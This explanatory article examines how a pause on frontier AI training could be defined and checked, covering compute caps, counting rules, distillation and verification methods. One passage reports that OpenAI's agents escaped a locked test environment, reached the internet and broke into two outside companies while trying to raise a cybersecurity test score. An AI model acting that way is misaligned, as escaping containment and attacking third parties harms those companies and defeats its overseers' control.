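# What a pause on frontier AI training forbids, and how each definition could be checked

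## What a pause on AI training has to specify

A pause on AI training is a commitment or legal duty to stop a specified kind of AI development for a set time or until some condition is met. Proposals usually concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, which a few companies build in very large data centres. Supporters want time for research on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend), for better security, and for governments to prepare. Critics reply that rivals would carry on, or that delay would do more harm than good. A pause has to specify which activities must stop, because otherwise a company cannot reliably comply and an outsider cannot check whether it has.

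Training means running a model on data and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the results. One training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Developers also run small experiments, prepare data, test models, train them further after the main run, and run finished models for customers. An instruction to "stop training" might cover nearly all of this work or only a small part of it.

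### Halts called for and announced

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the model OpenAI had released earlier that month, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, but "powerful" has no standard measure. A lab could have read it as more computation, more weights or higher test scores. A model could exceed GPT-4 on one of these measures but not another, because a better training method can produce higher scores with less computation. OpenAI also left GPT-4's size and training computation out of its technical report, so a rival lab that wanted to comply would have had to guess the limit.

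No major lab stopped training after the 2023 proposal. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the trouble with the proposal was the question "what would you do with the extra time?", since the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. His objection is about purpose, but it also bears on wording, because nobody can tell when a pause has achieved its purpose unless that purpose is stated.

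OpenAI halted training in July 2026. On 21 July the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face (which hosts AI models and data) and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its own model training. That description fits several different events. OpenAI might have stopped every process that updates a model's weights, or only the largest run, or only the training of the agents involved in the breach. The pause might have lasted two days or two months. Altman's remark indicates how seriously he took the incident, but it contains almost nothing that someone could check as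 a commitment.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development should that become necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their reason, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, was that some companies may be close to automating AI research completely. OpenAI backed the effort and said it hoped to help develop "the tools and mechanisms" for pacing, alongside other labs and under the US government's lead (statement reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Whereas the 2023 letter had asked for a halt, the 2026 letter asked for the tools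 to carry one out. This made the wording of a pause a practical question, because nobody can design those tools without knowing what they have to measure.

Early attempts to define pacing settle only some of its terms. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level appear within a given jurisdiction. This definition specifies a kind of limit and a territory but leaves the capability test to be decided later. In a September 2026 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), a group of state lawmakers called on the labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing scheme immediately and to cooperate until progress on alignment and safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. The letter gives a condition for ending the effort, but the condition is hard to apply because safety and capability have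 no common scale for comparing them.

The most detailed announcement so far came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He did not call this a pause. In the same essay he describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI brings great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. In the passage on the delay, which StanislavKrym (2026) posted to the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he says the purpose is to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress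 by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Anthropic's pause therefore specifies a stage of work, a minimum length, a purpose and a condition for extension, which is much more than either earlier halt specified. It also has a large exception, since Anthropic did not pause its smaller-scale research. According to a footnote to the essay, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), this research will let the company recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic gave no numerical threshold to separate smaller-scale research from the pretraining it put off.

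How much the exception matters depends on what the pause is meant to delay. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a six-week hold on pretraining with research continuing in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The hold delayed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thought the true figure was a little higher. This need not contradict Amodei, who was writing about the date of Anthropic's next model. A model can arrive weeks late while the research that leads to more dangerous systems loses hardly any time. Lifland's figure comes from a forecasting model and should be treated with caution, but if progress comes mainly from research, stopping one large run while research continues would leave most of that progress intact.

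### The stages of making a model

The Anthropic delay applied to pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of data, mostly text. During this stage, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from which training can resume after a hardware fault, or a year later with new data.

Post-training then turns a predictor of text into a useful assistant or agent. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. After training, the developer runs the model to produce outputs, which is called inference. Training and inference overlap. Reinforcement learning involves a large amount of inference, because the model has to generate a great many attempts for the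 software to score. Models also write data and code used to build their successors.

A rule that covers only one stage leaves the others unrestricted, and the relative importance of the stages changes over time. A pause on pretraining alone would cover less of what matters now than it would have in 2023, when it would have covered most of it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that planned laws in several jurisdictions were based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs would produce better models, just as companies were turning to "reasoning" at inference time, where a model works through a problem at length before it answers.

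A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that if Anthropic had just finished pretraining a new generation of models, it would want its chips for post-training anyway, so a gap before the next pretraining run would be part of its normal work cycle. The commenter offered no evidence that this had happened, but the announcement doesn't rule it out, because a delay can only be measured against a schedule and Anthropic has not published its schedule. To confirm that Anthropic really lost six weeks, an outsider would need a training plan written before the decision.

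### The parts of a complete definition

The gaps in these halts point to six things that the text of a pause has to settle.

A pause on AI training must first specify what it governs, which could be a training run, a model, a company or a data centre. This choice can determine whether a company complies. For example, suppose the limit is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a company carries out three runs of 6 × 10²⁵ operations each in one year. Each run takes place in a different data centre, and the second and third start from the checkpoint produced by the previous run. The company complies if the limit applies to each run or each data centre. If the limit applies to the finished model, the company is in breach, because the model's training totals 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. The company would also breach a limit on its total training in a year, even if the three runs were unrelated.

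Then there is the quantity. The candidates include the amount of computation, the number of weights (also known as parameters), the accuracy with which a model predicts text, its performance on tests of dangerous skills, and the share of a company's computing power that goes to research. Computation is the most common choice, and it comes in two units that look confusingly alike. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. As a total, FLOP measure how much computation a run used. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measure how fast a chip or a cluster of chips works. The two stand to each other as distance to speed:

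FLOP = FLOP/s × seconds of running time

An advanced AI chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so 100,000 of them have a combined speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Running at full speed for a hundred days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds), they would perform 8.64 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Real training uses only part of that capacity, and at 40 per cent the total falls to about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A limit in FLOP restricts how much training a model gets, whereas a limit in FLOP/s restricts only the hardware, since a developer can still reach any total by running slower hardware for longer. If a text confuses the two units, it is unclear whether it restricts training or hardware.

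The limit is the value that the quantity may not exceed. It can be zero, as in a ban on all pretraining. It can also be set at the value of an existing system, as in the 2023 call for a pause, but then somebody has to publish that value.

A pause also needs a baseline date from which it counts new computation or freezes existing models. Suppose a model had received 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP before that date and receives another 5 × 10²⁵ after it. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on new training would permit this, but the same limit on all the model's training would not, since the total is 1.3 × 10²⁶. Runs already in progress on the baseline date need their own rule, because otherwise every developer has a reason to start a large run just before it. The pause also needs to specify when it ends, either on a calendar date or when a testable condition is met.

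A pause also has to specify its exceptions. Few proposals would stop everything, and there are good reasons to exempt safety research, security fixes and the service that customers already use. But an exception for "small experiments" or "safety work" needs its own measured quantity and a limit on that quantity. Otherwise the developer decides case by case what the rule covers, which is roughly the situation with Anthropic's smaller-scale research.

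Finally, a pause has to specify who may change the limit, grant an exception, or declare the pause over. In Anthropic's case, the company itself decides. Its stated condition allows for a longer delay, and nothing outside the company prevents a shorter one. For legislation, Amodei proposes giving the government power to block training or deployment that presents an unacceptable risk, under a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A fixed numerical limit requires fewer such judgements from day to day, though someone must still choose the number and revise it when it goes out of date.

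### What a verifier has to find out

A verifier is any outsider who checks compliance, such as an auditor, a regulator, a rival company or another state. It has to check whether the figures the developer declared are true and whether the developer left anything out. Nuclear inspectors call these the correctness and the completeness of a declaration, and Iraq shows why they treat the two separately. The International Atomic Energy Agency had inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material for years, but inspectors uncovered its undeclared weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991.

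Suppose a company declares one training run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A verifier can check that figure against the run's logs, the number of chips used, the hours they ran, and the size of the model and its training data. Even perfect records of that run would be almost no help in finding out whether there was a second one. To check that, the verifier has to account for all the chips that could have carried it out, including those the company rents from others.

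Developers can easily calculate most of the quantities above, either from the size of the model and the amount of data, which they choose, or from their software's records of what each chip does. An outsider sees buildings, power lines, some chip purchases and, eventually, a product. This is enough to set an upper bound on the amount of training computation. If a site has enough chips and electricity for 10²⁰ FLOP/s, then no more than 8.64 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training can have taken place there in a hundred days. But the same chips can also run models for customers, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether the site was used for one large training run, many small experiments or no training at all.

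Other quantities are harder for outsiders to observe. The number of parameters can be read from the model file, but the company guards that file closely because anyone who copies it has the model. Measuring how well an unreleased model predicts text requires running it. The division of computing power between research and customers appears only in the company's internal records, under labels its staff chose. Opening all of this to inspection would expose trade secrets and might help thieves, so a verifier can rarely ask for everything.

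Amodei's September essay calls for embedded evaluators, outside experts with access much like an employee's, and describes them as the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable. He cites the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's own staff. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. An earlier review with inside access produced an estimate that nobody could have derived from power bills and product launches. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, ABC News reported.

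Evaluators with this access could settle much of the remaining uncertainty about the six-week delay. They could compare the old training plan with the new one and check what the company used the idle chips for in December. They can test a company's claims much more easily than they can discover what it withholds, although staff may tell them some of it. Another commenter on LessWrong expected someone to blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. Evaluators can report only on companies that let them in. A pause across several countries would also have to account for chips in places without evaluators. Amodei's plan leaves agreement with authoritarian governments to its third step, and he acknowledges that their compliance will be hard to verify.

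## Capping the compute of a single training run

The simplest numerical definition of a pause caps the training compute of any single run, measured in total FLOP. A developer may start any number of runs that will stay below the cap, but none that will exceed it. Developers can calculate the total before a run begins because they choose the model, the data and the chips in advance, whereas nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.

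### Two ways to calculate the total

One method starts from the model and its data. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the chips perform about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a prediction. They then work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations. That makes two operations per parameter on the way forward and four on the way back:

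training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The formula leaves out some computation, mainly the comparisons a model makes between the tokens in a passage, which take more compute as passages get longer. The error is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), tested the formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6 per cent.

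The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × running time

Utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves, is typically between 20 and 60 per cent for language models, because chips have to wait for data and for one another. The H100, an Nvidia chip often used as the unit of measurement in this field, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 of them perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. They reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days, and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days. Training the 200-billion-parameter model above would take them 52 days.

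The peak speed depends on how precisely the chips store numbers, and the figure of 10¹⁵ applies to 16-bit numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so at the same utilisation the 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a day and a half. A verifier who assumes 16 bits when the developer used 8 will underestimate the total by half.

Erben and colleagues recommend counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well. In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler recommend that rules refer to "operations" and drop "floating-point", which describes only one way of storing numbers. Erben and colleagues make an exception for experimental models with one-bit weights, suggesting that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16. They derive this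 figure from the energy such models save, but saving energy does not reduce the number of operations, so a verifier who accepted the lower figure would no longer be measuring compute.

Sparse models change the answer much more. In a mixture-of-experts model, the most common kind of sparse model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so the formula must count only the active parameters. For example, a model might have a trillion parameters, with 50 billion active for any one token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the full trillion in the formula would give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twenty times too high.

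The parameter formula can also greatly underestimate a run's compute, because it omits the computation that produces training examples during the run. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only 10¹¹ to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues. Counting only the learning step would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. The formula also omits the computation that language models use to generate many attempts during reinforcement learning. The hardware formula includes all of this computation if it runs on the chips being counted.

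### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed treaty text based on such a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could do runs below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone.

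A developer would have to report a run between the two limits before it starts and hand over the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the coalition's technical body could ask for checkpoints or halt the run. That body could also grant exceptions to the ban, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. The draft also sets a lower cap on further training of existing models and bans some AI research.

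To stop anyone from secretly exceeding these limits, the draft allows a cluster outside monitored sites to have no more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same combined speed.

MIRI explains in a LessWrong post why it chose 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous system, so MIRI prefers a limit that is too low to one that is too high. It set the limit just below the training compute of several 2025 models that it considered capable but not yet dangerous, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. It also wanted a buffer, because better algorithms would let developers get more out of 10²⁴ FLOP by the time a treaty took effect. A run of that size cost around a million dollars at the time of the post.

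If nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, nobody can show that 10²⁴ FLOP is safe, and the authors accept that their number is a gamble. One commenter thought 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that many operations in little more than a day, and the commenter concluded that a plan should not depend on enforcing such a low limit.

The lower limit, 10²² FLOP, is meant to leave hobbyists alone. Scher and colleagues note that models trained with this much compute have so far appeared harmless and that nobody would train one by accident. By monitoring training runs in the band above this limit, the coalition could also see whether developers were getting better results from the same compute, and lower the limits if they were.

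The limit of 16 chips follows from the other two limits. With 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore enter the monitored band, at 10²² FLOP, in 7.3 days, but would have to keep a run secret for two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own more. A lower limit would be safer, but small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily locate a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. MIRI concedes that even the limit of 16 probably cannot be monitored reliably.

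The draft also specifies how to count operations at different levels of numerical precision. The FLOP count is either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't lower it.

### Limits in other proposals

Other authors have chosen much higher numbers. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "compute pause button" that would work by restricting access to chips. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, is a plan to prevent human extinction from AI for at least 20 years. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) is an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who has since revised it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the limits in these three proposals with MIRI's:

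| Proposal | Training ban above (FLOP) | Training licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Speed ban above (FLOP/s) | Speed licensed or monitored above (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | none | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none | none | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |

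The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less firm than it looks. They cite 10²⁵ FLOP as a threshold that regulatory proposals often use to trigger closer scrutiny of a run, and they want an expert panel to revise the limit regularly.

The highest ban threshold in the table is a thousand times the lowest. The cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 3 days, 10²⁵ in a month and 10²⁷ in eight years. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have been illegal under the two lower bans, while the two higher ones would allow a run with 26 times as much compute. Miotti and Aguirre rely on licences to control runs below their bans, so the strictness of their proposals depends largely on how readily a regulator would license runs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

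In Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, the pause would begin with the US government asking companies to halt any new training run that "might exceed" 10²⁷ FLOP. The request would cover companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. Because of the word "might", a verifier could judge a run by its planned size instead of waiting for it to exceed the limit. The request would not cover runs already in progress, since it applies only to new ones.

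### What a limit on speed adds

A cap on total compute is hard to enforce early in a run, because the first weeks of an illegal run look just like those of a legal one. A cap on FLOP/s applies from the first second, and an inspector can check it in one visit by counting the chips and looking up their peak speed. Checking total compute requires a record of everything the chips did for months.

A speed cap also sets a minimum time for a run to exceed the compute cap. The limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path* equals the peak speed of 10,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster could perform only about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Erben and colleagues report that large runs usually last two to four months and will probably never last longer than a year. If the speed limit applies to a whole cluster, it is the tighter of the plan's two limits, and the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would matter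 only to someone who had broken the speed limit or linked several clusters.

Speed caps can also restrict how a model is used after training, whereas a cap on training compute does not limit how many chips a finished model can run on. Aguirre intends his limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s for inference, and *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that stop a model from running faster than a set speed. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 200 billion parameters needs 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Under Aguirre's limit, it could still produce up to 250 million tokens per second.

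A speed cap does not limit a run's total compute, and it also requires a definition of a cluster, since two sites that each comply may be working on the same model. Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, can exchange data faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task over a network. They also limit the cluster's total memory. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider memory and network measurements too complex and variable to trigger a pause, but useful for secondary checks.

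### What counts as one run

A cap on each run is only as strict as its definition of a run. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, including pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Under this definition, developers cannot easily avoid the cap by giving training another name. But the definition does not specify where one run ends and the next begins.

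When training restarts from a checkpoint, the compute count has to continue from that checkpoint. Erben and colleagues report that hardware failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, and they expect a failure every half hour on clusters of 100,000 chips. If every restart began a new run, no run on the cluster of 10,000 H100s with a failure every three hours would be recorded as larger than 4.3 × 10²² FLOP. A developer could train one model on that cluster for years under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

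The definition also has to settle whether wasted work counts, because the hardware formula includes repeated work and the parameter formula does not. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, raised his cost estimates by half to allow for bugs and cluster problems. With the same allowance, a run planned at 8 × 10²³ FLOP would use 1.2 × 10²⁴ by the hardware formula and break MIRI's cap, but it would comply by the parameter formula. Losses can be much smaller than this. Failures during the training of Llama 3 reduced utilisation by only about 1 per cent.

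Parallel branches create a harder case. Suppose a developer trains a model for 6 × 10²³ FLOP, makes four copies, and trains each copy on different data for another 3 × 10²³. Each of the four models has then been trained for a total of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below a cap of 10²⁴. The developer can then merge them into one model by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. Erben and colleagues would count the shared training once and add the four branches, which puts the merged model at 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the cap even though each of the four was under it.

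Erben and colleagues are less strict about two related cases. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model out of ten finished models of 10²⁵ FLOP each, they would count only the largest, giving 10²⁵ rather than 10²⁶. They admit that developers could use this to hide compute. They would also ignore branches that the developer discards, because these do not contribute to the final weights. Leaving these out makes sense for their purpose of helping EU regulators identify the most capable models. It suits a pause less well, because researchers learn from failed branches, and a pause is usually meant to slow that learning too.

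A workable definition would count as one run all training that starts from the same checkpoint during the pause, or whose results the developer later combines, wherever and whenever it took place. This would cover the restarts, the branches and the merger in the examples above. Inspectors would need a record of which checkpoint each process loaded and saved. The definition would also move the cap partway from limiting the compute of a single process towards limiting the compute used over a model's whole history.

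### Checking a declared run

To confirm a declared total with the hardware formula, a verifier needs the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation. Inspectors can count the chips, look up the peak speed in a datasheet once they know the number format, and read the running time from logs. Utilisation is the least certain of the four. It usually falls between 20 and 60 per cent, so a verifier who knows only the other three can be wrong by a factor of three.

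Erben and colleagues want developers to report two estimates of a training run's compute, one based on the hardware and one based on the parameters and data. In 23 models for which both were available, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. An earlier comparison they cite found differences of up to a factor of 2. They regard a gap of more than a factor of 10 as evidence that a developer has broken the reporting rules.

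That tolerance suits a law that sorts models by order of magnitude, but it is too wide for a ban. Suppose a developer reports 5 × 10²³ FLOP by one method and 3 × 10²⁴ by the other. The sixfold gap would not count as suspicious, even though the two figures fall on opposite sides of a cap of 10²⁴. Averaging them does not settle whether the run is legal, because the answer depends on which mean is used. Erben and colleagues recommend the geometric mean in their main text, which here gives 1.2 × 10²⁴, and the harmonic mean in an annex, which gives 8.6 × 10²³. The rules for a pause could instead use the higher estimate, or require developers to plan for no more than half the cap.

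Agreement between the two estimates proves little if the developer made up both. The parameter formula depends on the size of the model and its training data, which companies treat as trade secrets. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware formula partly because it requires developers to disclose less, but its inputs also come from the developer unless someone else has access to the machines.

Electricity use provides a partly independent check. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power use of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on that cluster should consume roughly 700 megawatt-hours. A verifier can compare this figure with the utility's meter readings. Cloud companies also know how many chips each customer used, for how long and with what network connections. Their records give an upper limit on a customer's training compute, though they are less useful when the cloud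 company and the developer are the same firm.

These measurements show how much computation the chips did, but the verifier also has to know whether they were training a model or running one. Network traffic can help distinguish the two, because thousands of chips constantly exchange weight updates in a large training run, while inference can run on small, separate groups of chips. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to distinguish, and current tools cannot measure how a chip divides its computation between simultaneous tasks.

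The MIRI draft combines on-site inspectors, cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to see whether the results match. Scher and colleagues would also let the coalition slow the connections between chips, so that a site could serve customers but not easily train a large model. If none of this gave enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off. Erben and colleagues discuss chips that log their own activity for inspectors. The logs could expose both false and missing declarations, but the technology did not exist when they wrote.

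### Finding undeclared runs

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators look for undeclared runs by mapping large clusters, requiring cloud companies to identify their biggest customers and protecting whistleblowers. Regulators would also have a reason to investigate if a model did much better on tests than expected from its declared compute, although a better algorithm could produce the same result.

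The lower the cap, the harder it is to find a hidden run that breaks it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. They cite an image classifier that found every site above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it. Detecting even larger sites is uncertain if their operators conceal them. Records of chip sales help, but researchers could trace only 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million would remain unaccounted for even after further work.

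By the hardware formula, a site with 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would take 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, 290 days to reach 10²⁵ and about 80 years to reach 10²⁷. Satellites cannot reliably pick out a site that small. A verifier could enforce the highest cap mainly by watching large data centres, but MIRI's cap would require an account of nearly every AI chip in the world. This is why the draft agreement gathers chips into monitored sites before it relies on anyone's declaration.

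## Adding up compute across stages, models and runs

A compute cap on each training run leaves a gap even if every developer declares everything. A company can train one model to just below the cap, use it to generate training material, and train a second model on that material, also to just below the cap. Both runs comply, although much of the second model's ability comes from the first. A cap on cumulative compute closes this gap by adding up the compute from several pieces of work, but "cumulative" can refer to three different totals.

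The stage total covers all the training of one model's own weights, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The lineage total adds the compute used to produce the other models and the machine-written data that went into that model. The developer total covers everything a company trains in a period, such as a year, including models it never releases.

If training that resumes from a checkpoint counts as part of the same run, a per-run cap covers nearly as much compute as a cap on the stage total. Caps on the lineage and developer totals cover much more.

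### Distillation, synthetic data and reward models

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The student can learn to match the probability the teacher gives to each possible next token, or it can train on text the teacher has generated. Both take compute to train the teacher, run it to produce the examples, and train the student. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI published an analysis of compute metrics with writers from Google DeepMind, which found that policies typically count only the student's training. One of its examples is DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities using 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute.

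A narrow count can make a model look very cheap. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, the teacher from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. Researchers often leave out the teacher too, which is fair for comparing students but would exempt the teacher under a compute cap. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), which compares ways of training students, reports 16.42 GPU-hours for one method and states that this excludes preparing the teacher.

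Synthetic data is text that a model generates for use in training. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations per parameter as training on one, so if the model generating the data is three times as large as the model training on it, generating the data takes about as much compute as one pass of training on it. Epoch AI puts the compute used to generate synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, at about 25 per cent of the model's pretraining compute budget, and calls this a relatively extreme case.

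Developers now use synthetic data on a much larger scale. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence produced about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest has about 23.6 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model with the same number of active parameters would need 4.7 × 10²³ FLOP to generate 10 trillion tokens, or 22 per cent of the pretraining compute. If the developer kept only one draft in five, generating the data would take more compute than pretraining the model.

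A reward model scores another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Developers may generate millions of responses to train one. The reward model's weights never become part of the finished model, so adding up the finished model's training stages leaves out the compute used to train the reward model. Yet according to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers credited a strong reward model and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

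### How training compute now divides

When governments first proposed compute thresholds, the standard view was that pretraining took about 99 per cent of a model's training compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20 per cent. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training, a form of post-training, was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total.

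For some products, later training already uses more compute than training the base model did. The software company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. About a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from that base, a Cursor executive said in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Composer 2.5 uses the same base, and Cursor said that extra training and reinforcement learning made up 85 per cent of its compute, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If the remaining 15 per cent is Moonshot's work, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot had used on the base.

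Cursor's figures are for specialising a model that it did not pretrain. For *K2-Horizon*, which started from scratch, pretraining still took most of the compute. The largest companies publish no such breakdown, but SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. A pause that counted only pretraining would have counted no new compute for any of these later models.

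### One model under four counting rules

Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer trains a teacher model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses another 1 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic data with it. The developer then pretrains a student model on that data with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses 2 × 10²⁵ more to train the student with reinforcement learning.

| What the rule counts for the student | Sum (in units of 10²⁵ FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Under the cap? |
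|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 3 | 3 × 10²⁵ | yes |
| All of its own training | 3 + 2 | 5 × 10²⁵ | yes |
| Its own training and the synthetic data | 3 + 2 + 1 | 6 × 10²⁵ | yes |
| Its own training, the synthetic data and the teacher | 3 + 2 + 1 + 8 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | no |

The total varies almost fivefold, although the developer did the same work in every case. A per-run cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would also allow all of this work, since the largest run, the teacher's, used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

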